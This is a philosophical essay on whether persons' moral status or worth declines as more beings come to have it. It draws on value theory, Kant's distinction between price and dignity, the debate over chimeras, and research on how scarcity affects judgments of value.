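# Does moral status lose value when more beings have it?

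## The question and the claims it runs together

A being has moral status if it matters morally in its own right, so that others owe it certain treatment for its own sake. Most philosophers hold that ordinary adult humans all have moral status to the same degree, and most trace it to capacities such as sentience, reason or self-awareness. People discussing overpopulation and cloning sometimes worry that these capacities, or the beings who have them, are worth less the more of them there are. If they were right, creating a new person would reduce the worth of the people who already exist. The worry belongs to ethics and value theory, the study of what makes things good, and it bears on having children, engineered beings and artificial minds.

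Suppose humans discover a second species of persons, eight billion of them, living on their own planet. They match humans in every capacity that could bear on how one ought to treat them. They feel pain, plan for old age, argue about justice and know that they will die. Does anyone on Earth have less worth after the discovery than before it?

A night nurse in Porto reasons, feels and plans just as she did before news of the other species broke, so it would be odd to tell her that killing her is now a less serious wrong. If greater numbers did make it less serious, the change would have happened when the other species evolved, which is even odder. Yet it would not be silly for her to feel that something had changed, because humans had been the only known creatures of a certain kind and are now one of two such species.

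The newcomers' own status is easier to settle. The main argument of *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* starts from the premise that two beings deserve different degrees of moral consideration only if there is a relevant difference between them. By stipulation, there is no such difference between humans and the newcomers, so the newcomers have whatever status the nurse has. The same reasoning implies that the nurse has the same status on Tuesday as she had on Monday, unless the number of other persons in the universe is itself a relevant difference. Anyone who thinks she has lost status must hold that this number is relevant.

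### Status and value

According to *The Grounds of Moral Status*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an entity has moral status if and only if it matters, to some degree, for its own sake. A being with moral status is called a moral patient. On most views, a dog is a moral patient because there is some reason to spare it pain regardless of how this affects anyone else. A parked car has no moral status, so a vandal who smashes its windscreen wrongs only the owner. Many philosophers also speak of full moral status, the kind that ordinary adult humans have. Its central feature is a very stringent presumption against killing the being, experimenting on it or otherwise interfering with it. Some writers add strong reasons to aid the being and treat it fairly.

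A status-conferring capacity is a capacity that gives a being its moral status. Philosophers disagree about which capacities these are. In *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status*, Clarke and Savulescu (2021) list proposals for what full status requires: the ability to will (Warren Quinn), planning for the future (Peter Singer), self-awareness (Jeff McMahan), the capacity to take part in communal relationships (Thaddeus Metz) and the capacity to care (Agnieszka Jaworska). A bearer is any being, human or not, that has the capacities at issue. McMahan's "superchimp" is a chimpanzee that acquires the mental capacities of a ten-year-old child, perhaps through gene editing. Clarke and Savulescu find it intuitive that it should then have a ten-year-old's status. Creating a superchimp would add one bearer to the world.

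Dignity, in the sense that matters most for this question, is the unearned worth that all persons share equally. A judge has no more of it than the man she sends to prison. But Palacios-González (2015), in *Human dignity and the creation of human–nonhuman chimeras*, notes that there is no consensus about what the word means. An article in the bioethics journal Dignitas treats "human dignity" as signalling that human beings are exceptional and distinct from other creatures. A second species of persons would clearly make humans less exceptional, but it is much less clear that it would reduce the worth all persons share.

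Final value is the value a thing has for its own sake, not for what it brings about. A friendship plausibly has a good deal of final value, whereas a banknote has none. Contributive value is the amount by which one more being or life makes the world better or worse. If a couple have a daughter, the contributive value of her life is the difference in value between the world with her and the world without her, which may be more or less than how good her life is for her.

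Moral status differs from both kinds of value. Persson (2021), in *Synthetic Life and the Value of Life*, illustrates this with an antique vase. If the vase falls and breaks, the world has lost something valuable, but nobody has wronged the vase, because nothing can be good or bad for it. Persson holds that a being has moral status only if things can have positive or negative value to it, and that this status is completely independent of the being's own value. He also complains that writers on synthetic life confuse the two so often that he had trouble making sense of the literature.

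The separation holds in the other direction too, as a thought experiment about duplicates brings out. Kamm (2000), in *Cloning and Harm to Offspring*, imagines a person whom everybody else would happily exchange for an exact copy, since they care only about her genes and traits and not about her in particular. Her value to others, as this individual, is then nil. Her right to life is as strong as anyone's, Kamm argues, because she is not replaceable to herself, and a promise to put a perfect copy in her place would not compensate her for being killed. Kamm also points out that a drawing by Degas gets some of its value from its history, since it expresses an artist's view of nature and a monkey did not produce it at random. A person who discovered that she was a clone would keep all her rights. (Kamm's own heading for this discussion is "The Value of a Person", which shows how readily careful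 writers use "value" for the thing that grounds rights.)

The strength of the reasons for helping a being does not establish its moral status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of a human and a rabbit who both face death. If the human would lose far more by dying, there is far more reason to save the human, even if the two have the same status. So if there were less reason to rescue or create a person in a crowded world than in an empty one, that would not show that persons in the crowded world had a lower status.

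### The objection in premises

The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov came about as close as anyone to saying outright that moral status loses value when more beings have it. In a 1988 television interview, excerpted in Bill Moyers Journal's *Bill Moyers Rewind* (2008), he said of overpopulation, "The more people there are, the less one individual matters." His surrounding remarks are about hunger and scarcity, and he lists human dignity, democracy and convenience among the things lost to overpopulation. He did not derive his conclusion from the rarity of reason or self-awareness, so an argument for it has to come from somewhere else.

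The argument below reconstructs what a person would have to believe to treat the number of beings with moral status as a reason against creating people. No philosopher seems to have defended it in this form. It can be called the scarcity objection or the numerosity objection, though neither is an established label.

1. Persons have their worth because of certain capacities, such as reason and self-awareness.
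2. What is valuable becomes less valuable as it becomes more common.
3. Creating new bearers makes those capacities more common.
4. So creating new bearers lowers the worth of existing bearers.
5. That is a reason against creating them.

The debate about chimeras, organisms that combine whole cells from genetically different organisms, is a natural place to look for the scarcity objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human/Non-Human Chimeras* lists five main arguments, among them appeals to unnaturalness, to moral confusion and to human dignity, and none of them depends on how many beings have moral status. The closest argument is one by Phillip Karpowicz, Cynthia Cohen and Derek van der Kooy, which Palacios-González examines. They held that creating a chimera with human-like mental capacities would diminish or eliminate the possibility that humans could exercise the capacities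 associated with dignity. Palacios-González replies that, by this reasoning, the birth of any intelligent alien anywhere in the universe would make all humans less able to exercise those capacities, which is clearly false. He adds an example from the philosopher David DeGrazia: the discovery of a living *Homo floresiensis*, a small extinct relative of modern humans, would not reduce anyone's power to reason or choose. The reply works against Karpowicz and his colleagues' claim but not against the scarcity objection, because a defender of that objection can grant that everyone reasons as well as ever and still say that the ability to reason has become less valuable because more beings have it.

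Persson asks a related question about whether life in general would lose value if humans learned to make it from non-living matter. He finds it unlikely that existing life would lose any. But he sets moral status aside at the outset, so even the opposite conclusion would not have implied anything about the nurse's rights.

The first premise is close to orthodoxy. The second is open to doubt, since rarity may not create value at all. The third is true if "common" refers to the number of instances, but less obviously true if it refers to a proportion, since a world that gained a billion persons and a trillion mice would have a smaller share of persons than before.

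The step to the fourth premise also has a gap, because it moves from the worth of capacities to the worth of the beings who have them. In many countries, turning eighteen is a condition for having the right to vote. The right does not depend on how valuable it is to be eighteen, so it makes no difference how many people reach that age in a given year. If reason confers status in the same way, the value of reason is irrelevant. To close the gap, a defender of the objection would have to hold that persons get their worth from the worth of their capacities, as a ring gets its price from its stone, and Premise 1 does not commit anyone to that view.

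The fifth line also doesn't follow directly from the fourth. A second baker in a village takes customers from the first without wronging him. Whether a decline wrongs someone depends on what has declined and whether they had a claim that it should not.

### Four things "worth less" could mean

When a country extends the vote to women, each man keeps his full right to vote, but he has about half his previous influence on the result and no longer belongs to a select group. If he complained that his vote was now "worth less", he would be correct about his influence and his exclusivity but wrong about the right itself. The scarcity objection is ambiguous between these three senses and a fourth.

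On the status reading, each bearer's moral status falls, so others owe her less. On the rank reading, she loses the distinction of being one of few or above the rest. On the contribution reading, each further bearer adds less value to the world than the one before. On the share reading, each bearer gets a smaller portion of resources and attention. Any one of these claims could be true while the other three were false.

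Some population ethicists have explored variable value views, on which an added good life contributes less the larger the population already is. (If n equally good lives had a joint value of √n, the first would add 1 and the hundred-and-first about 0.05.) On such a view, a girl who joins ten billion others in a world with plenty of resources and space might add almost nothing to its value, even though nobody has less because of her and humans are as distinctive as before. Killing her would still be as wrong as killing anybody else, because a view about how much good her arrival did doesn't settle what others owe her once she exists.

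The claim about share can be illustrated by a town of a thousand people that splits a fixed oil revenue equally among its residents. When a child is born, every cheque shrinks by about a tenth of one per cent. The portions can shrink this way even if nobody's life goes noticeably worse, the new life adds as much good as any earlier one, and being a resident never carried any prestige. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2010) has a worry of this type about robots. She thinks that people who treat them as peers will misassign responsibility and misappropriate resources. Someone could share this worry about where resources go without thinking that any human's moral status had dropped.

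A shrinking share can even be a sign that moral status has kept its value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers find a strong reason to distribute goods fairly among beings with full moral status, whereas a farmer need not worry about fairness between his cows and his chickens. The townspeople have to divide the revenue into one more share because the baby's claim is as good as theirs, which they would not have to do for a calf.

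If the second species of persons stays on its own planet, wants nothing from Earth, and each of its members adds as much good to the universe as a human does, then humans lose only rank, because they can no longer think of themselves as the only reasoning creatures. People can also lose rank when beings of higher status arrive. Agar (2013) argues in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status* that "post-persons", beings with a moral status superior to that of persons, are possible and that it would be bad to create them. Douglas (2012) explains in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed* that Agar bases this judgment on a prediction that creating post-persons would harm those who remain mere persons. But this loss of rank has little to do with numbers, since a handful of post-persons would be enough to put everyone else in second place, which even eight billion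 equals would not do.

The status reading is the hardest to isolate, because it is hard to believe. Suppose a remote, self-supporting human settlement grows until there are twice as many people as before. Everyone has plenty, every life adds as much as the last, and humans are still the only persons anyone knows of. If killing any one of them nevertheless became half as wrong, only their status would have fallen. This is not contradictory, but it is hard to reconcile with the equal wrongness thesis, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, on which a victim's age, intelligence, temperament and social circumstances make no difference to how wrong it is to kill her. Supporters of that thesis accept that two murders are worse than one, but this depends on the number of victims, not the number of people alive.

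The scarcity objection must keep to one of these senses from the second premise to the fifth. If the sense is status, the second premise becomes the claim that moral status weakens as more beings have it, and no fact about diamonds or stamps supports that. If it is contribution, the objection gives us at most a weaker reason to create people, since a life that adds less than the last one still adds something. If it is share, the capacities are irrelevant, because eight billion cattle would also need feeding. The second premise looks most secure if the sense is rank, because a distinction that everybody has is hardly a distinction. But the objection then depends entirely on its last step, which requires that people who are rare have some claim to stay rare.

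## Does being rare make something more valuable?

The second premise of the scarcity objection is that valuable things become less valuable as they become more common. Prices often behave this way. The textbook example is the puzzle of why diamonds cost thousands and water costs almost nothing, even though people need water to live and can do without diamonds.

Economists solve the puzzle with marginal utility, the benefit someone gets from one more unit of a good. Suppose a household would pay €100 for one barrel of water to drink, €40 for a second to cook with, €15 for a third to wash in and €5 for a fourth to water the tomatoes. If there is only one barrel per household, it can sell for as much as €100. If there are four, the seller has to lower the price to €5 to sell the last one, and since the barrels are identical, the others won't sell for more. A household that lost any one of the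 four would only have to stop watering its tomatoes. Now suppose the same household would pay €60 for a diamond, and there is only one diamond per household. The diamond can sell for €60 and a barrel for €5, although the four barrels give the household €160 of benefit and the diamond only €60.

A barrel of drinking water quenches the same amount of thirst whether it is the only barrel or one of four. Its price falls when there are more barrels because buyers can use another one instead.

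Nothing can replace the night nurse's ability to reason in this way. The birth of another person doesn't add to it, and if she lost it, the reasoning of eight billion strangers on another planet would not make up for the loss. A colleague could take over her dosage calculations, but nobody else could decide for her whether to forgive her brother. Similarly, a man who loves Schubert's string quintet gets as much out of the slow movement when a million other people love it too, and if he went deaf, their hearing would not help him.

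An ability can earn less on the market as more people have it. If ten accountants move to a town that had only one, she will probably have to lower her fees, though she is as good at her job as before. Other abilities become more useful as they spread. Being able to read is more useful when more people write, and someone who likes arguing about justice needs at least one other person who can argue back. So even if usefulness were all that mattered, abilities would not always lose value as more people gained them.

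### Can rarity make a thing good for its own sake?

A defender of the scarcity objection can reply that the worth of persons is not a price, so prices are the wrong evidence. They then need to claim that rarity adds to final value, the value something has for its own sake.

In the early twentieth century, the philosopher G. E. Moore held that a thing's intrinsic value depends solely on its intrinsic nature, and that anything exactly like it must have the same degree of intrinsic value. On this view, rarity cannot add to a thing's intrinsic value, because the number of similar things in the world is not part of its intrinsic nature. If a museum acquires a perfect duplicate of a beautiful bowl it owns, Moore's view implies that each bowl has the same intrinsic value that the first had alone.

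This doesn't settle the matter, because "intrinsic" can mean two things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* describes intrinsic value both as the value a thing has "in itself" and as the value it has "for its own sake". These may differ, since people might have reason to care about a thing for its own sake because of how it relates to other things. Kagan (1998), in *Rethinking intrinsic value*, argues that philosophers should at least leave this possibility open. One of his examples is the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation. Although the pen has served its purpose, Kagan suggests that its history makes the world richer for its continued existence. A pen of the same make without that history would have no such value. He even doubts, in a passage quoted in *Intrinsic value and intrinsic properties*, whether value that rests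 on intrinsic properties alone is worth studying.

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (2005) go further in *A Distinction in Value*. They argue that final value need not be intrinsic, and they allow that persons as well as things can have it because of their relational features. On their view, such value belongs to the pen itself rather than to a larger state of affairs, such as there being a pen with that history, which gets its value from the pen. In a Swedish article (2001), they give uniqueness and rarity as the relational properties that come to mind first. This is probably the best support for the second premise.

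Moore's own test for intrinsic value, which asks what value a thing would have if it existed entirely alone, also cannot show whether uniqueness adds to that value. Imagining the pen alone removes its connection with Lincoln but not its uniqueness, because the only thing in a universe must be the only one of its kind.

Even if some relational properties ground final value, rarity may not be one of them. Many rare things are worthless or bad, such as a one-off spelling mistake or a disease with three known sufferers. At most, rarity increases the value of things that are already valuable.

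Collectors know of only one sheet of a hundred Inverted Jennies, American 24-cent stamps from 1918 with the aeroplane printed upside down. If someone found ten thousand more, the price would collapse and owners would have less to boast about. It is hard to see what else the stamps would lose, since the misprint was never much of an achievement. If their rarity gave them final value, meaning value for their own sake, the find would reduce that value in each of the original hundred even if every collector had already died, and few people who don't collect stamps will believe that.

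Rarity does seem to make a moral difference for endangered animals, since shooting the last breeding pair of a rhino species is much worse than shooting two rhinos out of fifty thousand. But much of the difference comes from losing the species and all the descendants the pair might have had. The pain of a broken leg matters equally whether the rhino is one of the last pair or part of a large herd. The same could be true of persons. If only two humans were left, there would be an extra reason to keep them alive, and it would weaken as their descendants multiplied. That reason would add to what others already owed them, so even as it weakened, they would be owed no less than people ordinarily are.

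Unique paintings are a stronger example for someone who thinks rarity adds value, because people value them for their own sake. Suppose someone finds thirty unknown Vermeers in an attic in Delft, each as good as *The Milkmaid*. Insurers would have to reassess *The Milkmaid*, and if it burned, there would still be more known Vermeers than before the find. But the picture itself would look no worse. Its history, which Kamm's example of the Degas drawing depended on, would also be unchanged.

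A determined defender can still insist, without contradiction, that *The Milkmaid* would be slightly less precious if there were thirty more Vermeers. But this is harder to apply to persons, because whether they are rare depends on how one describes them. Described as reasoning animals, humans already number more than eight billion, too many to count as rare. Described in full, including her memories, her habits and the way she laughs, the nurse is one of a kind, and she will remain so however many people arrive, unless someone makes an exact copy of her mind. So if rarity were the source of her worth, she would have almost none left to lose under the first description, and ordinary newcomers could not take it away under the second. Discovering a second species makes a sharp difference only under a description like "member of the only known species of persons", and there humans lose the distinction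 of being the only one.

### What scarcity does to people's judgments

The second premise may be appealing partly because people tend to want things more when those things are hard to get. Worchel, Lee and Adewole (1975) ran the classic experiment on this, reported in *Effects of Supply and Demand on Ratings of Object Value*. They recruited 146 women from an introductory psychology class at the University of North Carolina and told them the study was about consumer preferences. They later discarded the data of twelve who refused to eat the study's cookies or became suspicious.

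Each student sat at a table with a glass jar that held either two or ten chocolate chip cookies. A second experimenter then came in and, for some students, only checked the supply. For others he swapped the jar for his own, so that ten cookies became two or two became ten. He said he was swapping them either because of how many cookies his own students were eating or because of a mix-up over whose cookies were whose. The first experimenter also told some students that many more people would take part, and others that few would. Each student then tasted a cookie and rated it.

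The table gives the students' average ratings of how much they would like to eat more of the cookies, from 1 (very much) to 9 (not at all).

| What the student saw | Many participants to come | Few participants to come |
|---|---|---|
| Ten cookies became two, because of high demand | 2.25 | 3.00 |
| Ten became two, by accident | 3.27 | 3.75 |
| Two throughout | 4.08 | 4.40 |
| Ten throughout | 5.64 | 5.46 |
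| Two became ten, by accident | 6.30 | 6.64 |
| Two became ten, because of low demand | 7.17 | 6.82 |

Students who saw two cookies throughout wanted more of them than students who saw ten throughout (p < .001). Scarcity affected suggested prices less consistently. When high demand had emptied the jar and many participants were still to come, students thought the cookies should cost 71.5 cents a pound on average, compared with 46.2 cents when the jar had been full throughout. But suggested prices did not differ significantly between a constantly scarce supply and a constantly plentiful one. Worchel and colleagues also found no significant effects on students' ratings of how good the cookies tasted.

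The bottom two rows are the most relevant to the scarcity objection. Students liked cookies less when the jar had just filled up than when it had been full all along. If people react to persons in a similar way, human beings might seem less valuable just after the discovery of a second species, although nobody would have thought they had little value if the two species had always known about each other.

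Worchel and colleagues worried that students had guessed the hypothesis and played along, so they reran four of the conditions with 68 new participants and a long questionnaire to detect suspicion. Two participants refused to taste the cookies, and 13 of the other 66 had guessed the hypothesis. Among the remaining 53, the averages followed the earlier pattern, but the evidence was weaker. The difference in liking between constant scarcity and constant abundance missed the usual threshold for significance, and the difference in attractiveness was not close to it. The difference in price was significant, though it had not been the first time. When the experimenters included the students who had guessed, the scarcity effects disappeared.

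No independent team seems to have published a direct replication. There is a good deal of evidence about scarcity and shopping in general, however. Barton, Zlatevska and Oppewal (2022), in *Scarcity tactics in marketing*, combined 416 effect sizes from 131 studies. Scarcity raised the desirability of products by 0.25 standard deviations on average, their perceived quality by 0.47 and people's willingness to pay by 0.47. These are modest effects, and an older meta-analysis by Michael Lynn had found a correlation of only 0.12 between scarcity and perceived value. (A better-known replication failure concerns something else. Collins, in *Replicating scarcity*, reports that only four of twenty studies gave a significant result when researchers repeated them, but the project was mainly about what being short of resources does to people, not about how they rate rare objects.)

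Scarcity can affect ratings because people treat it as a clue to quality. Worchel and colleagues suggest that students may have taken an emptying jar as a sign that other people liked the cookies. A result in the meta-analysis by Barton and colleagues fits this explanation. Shoppers were keener to buy practical products when high demand had made them scarce, by 0.41 standard deviations, but there was no detectable effect when the seller had restricted supply. For products that people buy for pleasure, restricted supply had the larger effect, perhaps because buyers partly want exclusivity. The number of persons in the universe doesn't indicate how well the nurse reasons, and anyone can check that by talking to her.

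Scarcity may affect how much people enjoy what they get as well as how much they want it, despite what the taste ratings might suggest. Barton and colleagues also found that scarcity raised reported enjoyment by 0.33 standard deviations, though this figure rests on only fourteen effect sizes. If a scarce cookie really is more enjoyable, scarcity benefits the person eating it, but only if she notices that the jar is nearly empty. The nurse's worth, however, can't plausibly depend on whether she or anyone else knows how large the population is.

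Another reason not to extend these findings to persons is that most of this research builds on commodity theory, the theory that people value any commodity to the extent that it is unavailable. As Barton and colleagues explain, a commodity in this sense must be useful to its possessor, and one person must be able to pass it on to another. Nobody can pass on their self-awareness, so the theory doesn't apply to it.

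A feeling that people matter less when there are more of them is weak evidence that they actually matter less, if the same people feel something similar about cookies. The second premise could still be true, since a judgment can be correct even if a bias would have produced it anyway.

### Price and dignity

Kant thought that persons have a kind of value that supply cannot lower. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (4:434–435), he distinguishes price from dignity. An equivalent can replace anything that has a price, but whatever has dignity is "raised above all price" and has no equivalent. *Dignity at the Limit*, a paper on Kant's idea and the French philosopher Jean-Luc Nancy, illustrates replaceability with two new pens of the same model. It makes no practical difference which one a person uses, and if one blots less than the other, a single scale can measure how much better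 it is.

Kant distinguishes two kinds of price. Things that serve general human needs, such as skill and diligence at work, have a market price. Things that merely please someone's taste, such as wit, have what English translators call a fancy price. An Inverted Jenny stamp has a fancy price. Kant holds that only morality, and humanity in so far as it is capable of morality, has dignity. Bostrom notes in *Dignity and Enhancement* (2008) that dignity for Kant is not a quantity, so nobody can have more or less of it.

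Persons can have a price as well as dignity. Someone who needs his car repaired can rank the local mechanics and put the liars and thieves at the bottom, and *Dignity at the Limit* treats this as compatible with Kant's view. He would go wrong only if he treated a mechanic's whole value as relative. When more good mechanics open garages, each one's price falls but their dignity stays the same.

The nineteenth-century philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer thought Kant's idea of absolute worth was as contradictory as the idea of an uncle who is nobody's uncle. In his view, a thing can have worth only in comparison with other things or for somebody's purposes. *Dignity at the Limit* gives the example of a woman who sells cars. She is valuable to the dealer because he wants to make money and she sells more than others would. If he hires people who sell more, her value to him can drop even though she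 hasn't changed.

The salesperson's case doesn't support the scarcity objection, because her worth falls when the newcomers are better at selling, not when there are more of them. If worth consists in how one compares with others, the arrival of eight billion equals doesn't lower the nurse's worth, since she is level with each of them, as she already was with everybody on Earth. Schopenhauer's other relation, worth for somebody's purposes, gives the objection more support. A dealer who needs five salespeople has little use for a sixth, however good she is. But this leads to the second premise only if persons are valuable for some purpose that a limited number of them can fulfil. It is difficult to say what that purpose would be or whose it is, and it isn't one of the nurse's own.

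Kant's defenders still have to explain, in reply to Schopenhauer, what non-comparative worth could be. They could call it a basic truth that needs no explanation, but *Dignity at the Limit* would accept that only as a last resort, and draws on Nancy for its own answer. Students can compare a professor with other professors, because as a professor she is an instance of a kind. But she is always more than the kinds she belongs to, and people meet this "more" when they meet her. Someone who humiliates an old woman in a nursing home wrongs her, and not merely a grandmother, a Catholic or a citizen. Much of Nancy's account is obscure, but it implies clearly enough that company is a condition of dignity and not a threat to it, since he thinks that meaning, and with it dignity, arises only where beings are present to each other.

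On David Velleman's plainer reading of Kant, dignity is a value that calls for a response to the person herself, and someone who weighs her against alternatives has misunderstood what kind of value it is. It would be true but irrelevant to say that other people are just as valuable. Muders (2024) explains in *Human Dignity as a Value* that Velleman also distinguishes what is good for a person from the value of the person. A pension may be good for the nurse, but this gives others a reason to care about it only if they have a reason to care about her.

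Muders suggests that one person's dignity is incomparable with another's, since otherwise it might be right to humiliate one innocent person to prevent the humiliation of two others. But he also compares dignity when he holds that all persons have it to the same degree and that cats rank lower. To be consistent, he must mean that dignity can't be exchanged. A value that can't be exchanged could still shrink over time, however. Kant's denial that dignity comes in amounts does rule out shrinking, though an opponent could question that denial.

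### Irreplaceable among billions

If a thing is irreplaceable, nothing else can make up for its loss. People often confuse this with rarity, because rare things tend to be hard to replace, but either can occur without the other. The Inverted Jenny is a rare stamp, but a collector whose copy burns may be fully satisfied with another from the same sheet. A child's stuffed rabbit may be one of two hundred thousand from the same factory and still be irreplaceable, as parents find when they try to substitute a new one.

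A person can be irreplaceable without being rare. If an identical twin dies, her sister's resemblance to her doesn't make the loss any smaller, and the same would be true of septuplets. Each person can be irreplaceable in this sense whether there are eight billion people or sixteen billion.

A barrel of water became cheap because another barrel could do its job. If no other person can take the nurse's place, adding more people cannot lower her value in the same way.

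A defender of the scarcity objection may complain that Kant's distinction begs the question, because it assumes what they deny, that a person's worth doesn't depend on how many persons there are. The complaint has some force against the distinction taken by itself, since nobody can prove that persons have dignity by defining a word. It has less force against the example of the twins, because one doesn't need to accept any theory of dignity to see that a daughter isn't worth less because she has a twin.

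Defenders of the view that moral status loses value when more beings have it also face a problem. They want to say that creating new persons takes something from existing persons that they had a claim to keep. If the worth of persons is a price, it may well fall as their numbers rise, but people generally have no claim that their price should stay high. If it is something weightier than a price, people might have a claim to keep it, but then the fact that prices fall as supply grows is no evidence that this worth falls too.

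An irreplaceable thing can be worth very little, like a bus ticket from a first date. So even if nobody can take the nurse's place, we can't conclude from this how much she matters, or that she will always matter the same amount. Someone could accept everything about the twins and still maintain that each person, though irreplaceable, matters a little less with every birth. But they couldn't explain this by pointing to substitutes, so they would need to say what else about a distant birth could cause it.

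## Does one being's moral status depend on how many others have it?

On the status reading of the scarcity objection, each person's moral status falls as the number of persons rises. A birth in Osaka would then slightly weaken the reasons everyone has not to kill the night nurse in Porto. The main argument against this has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A being's moral status depends only on its own capacities.
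2. The arrival of another being leaves those capacities unchanged.
3. So the arrival of another being leaves the first being's moral status unchanged.

The argument can be repeated for each newcomer, so it covers any number of them. Philosophers who disagree about which capacities matter can all use it. It doesn't require that all persons have the same status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts threshold conceptions, on which any being with the relevant capacity has the same status as any other, with scalar ones, on which more of the capacity brings a higher status. If the capacity were intelligence, a scalar conception would have the unwelcome implication that cleverer people have a stronger right not to be killed. Even then, a person's status would depend on how clever she is, not on how many other clever people there are.

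### Do newcomers change anyone's capacities?

The second premise can fail in particular cases. If the second species of persons brought a virus that destroyed human memory, the nurse might lose some of the capacities that give her moral status. But the damage would come from the virus rather than the number of persons, since one infected visitor could cause it and even eight billion healthy ones could not. Contact with others can also improve people's capacities, as when children learn to talk, which they can't do if they never meet anybody.

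Karpowicz, Cohen and van der Kooy in effect challenge the second premise when they claim that creating a chimera would leave humans less able to exercise the capacities associated with dignity. Their list of these capacities, which Palacios-González quotes from a 2005 paper, includes reasoning, choosing freely, acting for moral reasons, communicating in sophisticated ways, taking part in social relations, developing a religious or secular world-view, and showing sympathy in emotionally complex ways. They hold that no single capacity on the list is enough for dignity.

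DeGrazia's reply, which uses the example of a living *Homo floresiensis*, and Palacios-González's, which uses births among intelligent aliens, both seem correct. The second example involves no contact between the aliens and humans, so nobody on Earth could tell that the births had happened. Several capacities on the list can only be exercised with others, so a friendly new species would give humans more opportunities to exercise them.

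Karpowicz and his colleagues may not have meant to make a claim about existing humans. In the same sentence, they complain about treating "them" solely as a means to others' ends, which fits chimeras in a laboratory much better than the human population. Palacios-González also considers this reading, and objects that researchers need not treat a chimera that way. If this reading is right, the claim is about how people would treat a newcomer, not how her arrival would affect anyone else.

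The two replies support the second premise but not the first, since the same capacities could still confer less status than before. In *Chimeras and human dignity* (2008), Inmaculada de Melo-Martín makes the related complaint that neither side has made its case in the wider debate over whether chimera research threatens human dignity. In a passage that Palacios-González quotes, she says that those who deny the threat may be right and still not have addressed the one their opponents had in mind.

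The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on chimeras contains a closer match to the scarcity objection, though only as something an opponent might say. The objection is that new bearers of full moral status might lessen its value for existing humans, as a club's growth might lessen the value of membership. The entry answers that humans already create far more bearers by having children. The club comparison also fits the rank reading better than the status reading. An old member may be less proud of belonging after the club doubles in size, but the rules against expelling her are just as strict.

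### Do only a being's own properties count?

The argument from unchanged capacities depends mostly on its first premise. This premise is stronger than the first premise of the scarcity objection. Both say that persons have their worth because of their capacities, but this one adds that nothing else makes a difference. An astronaut has weight because she has mass, but she weighs about a sixth as much on the Moon as on Earth, even though her mass is the same. A defender of the scarcity objection could say that status depends on capacities in the way that weight depends on mass. They would then have to explain what else affects status, as gravity affects weight.

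Standard capacity accounts include nothing that would make one being's moral status depend on how many others have it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them, they base status on capacities that a being can exercise without anyone else taking part, rather than on its relations to others. The arguments for these accounts don't depend on numbers either. The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that anyone who rationally chooses anything must presuppose the supreme value of her own rational capacities and, by extension, of rational capacities in general. Critics doubt that choosing commits anyone to so much, but if the argument works, it works however many other people there are. The case for basing status on sentience is simpler. Pain matters because it is bad for whoever feels it, and a burn doesn't hurt less when more people are alive.

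A defender could appeal to moral particularism, the view that a property can matter in one context and not in another. A man who promises to lend his neighbour a saw normally has a reason to lend it, but perhaps not if the neighbour got the promise by lying about what he wanted to cut down. Similarly, the ability to reason might confer less status when more beings have it. Particularism allows for this possibility but gives no grounds to believe it. The lie explains why the promise might not count, and the defender needs a similar explanation for why greater numbers would reduce status.

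Some philosophers hold that a being's moral status can depend partly on its relationships to others. Eva Kittay holds that being someone's child is sufficient for full moral status, and Bonnie Steinbock holds that it raises the status of a being that already has some. Robert Nozick suggested that members of the same species may owe one another special treatment. Such accounts can explain why infants and people with severe cognitive impairments have strong claims on others. Relationships are usually an additional basis for those claims on these accounts, and sophisticated capacities are enough without them, so the nurse would keep her status even if all her relationships ended.

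The relationships these philosophers have in mind also don't weaken as numbers grow. When a couple have a second child, the first is still their child. If what matters is belonging to the same species, a baby born today has more fellow humans than one born in 1900, so more people have this kind of reason to protect him.

Numbers are more likely to matter on Elizabeth Anderson's account. She holds that a being can have rights against moral agents only if it can live with them on terms of mutual accommodation. A rat may be able to do this with people who love rats but not with most humans. People who can put up with one rat may find ten thousand impossible to live with, so perhaps a being could lose rights because there were too many of its kind. This is less likely to happen to persons because, unlike rats, they can negotiate, take turns and keep agreements, and most of them will never have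 to share a house. The persons on the other planet need no accommodation.

A defender could also propose that status depends on how close people are to those around them. In a village of two hundred, everyone may know the baker well, but in a city of ten million she walks past strangers all day, so her status might be lower there. But ten million people could live in fifty thousand such villages and be just as close to their neighbours, so the larger population would not itself lower anyone's status. The proposal also gives hermits very little status. McMahan objects more generally that relationship accounts explain only why particular agents have reasons to protect a being. Moral status is supposed to give every moral agent such a reason, including a Martian with no ties to any human.

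On one type of account, numbers clearly do affect status. A being has full moral status if members of its species normally have sophisticated cognitive capacities, even if it lacks them itself. McMahan tests this idea with his superchimps, chimpanzees enhanced to have the minds of ten-year-olds. Suppose scientists enhance a hundred out of a thousand chimpanzees. The ordinary chimpanzee is still the norm. If the superchimps then multiply to five thousand, sophisticated capacities become normal for chimpanzees, and the nine hundred ordinary ones rise in status although nothing about them has changed.

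This is a good objection to the account, but it doesn't help the scarcity objection, because the extra bearers raise the status of others. The superchimps' own status doesn't change, since their own capacities are sufficient for it. Anyone's status would fall only if enough ordinary chimpanzees were added that sophisticated capacities stopped being normal, and then only the ordinary chimpanzees would be affected. The account also depends only on proportions within a species, so eight billion persons of another species would not change what is normal for humans.

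Other accounts base status on recognition. Margaret Gilbert (2018) argues that if the rights that go with full moral status include the authority to demand respect for them, they must rest on an actual joint commitment, which is something people make together. But a joint commitment doesn't have to weaken as more people join it. If forty neighbours jointly commit to staying out of one another's gardens and ten more join, the original forty are as well protected as before, and against more people.

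Contractualists derive moral status from a hypothetical agreement among rational agents, and the number of agents could affect its terms. In a world with many people in need, the agents might settle for a weaker duty to rescue strangers, because a strong one would take over their lives. They would have no similar reason to weaken the rule against killing, since refraining from killing eight billion people takes no more effort than refraining from killing eight. A contractualist could therefore allow numbers to affect how much aid people owe one another without weakening protection from killing and other interference, which is the central part of full moral status.

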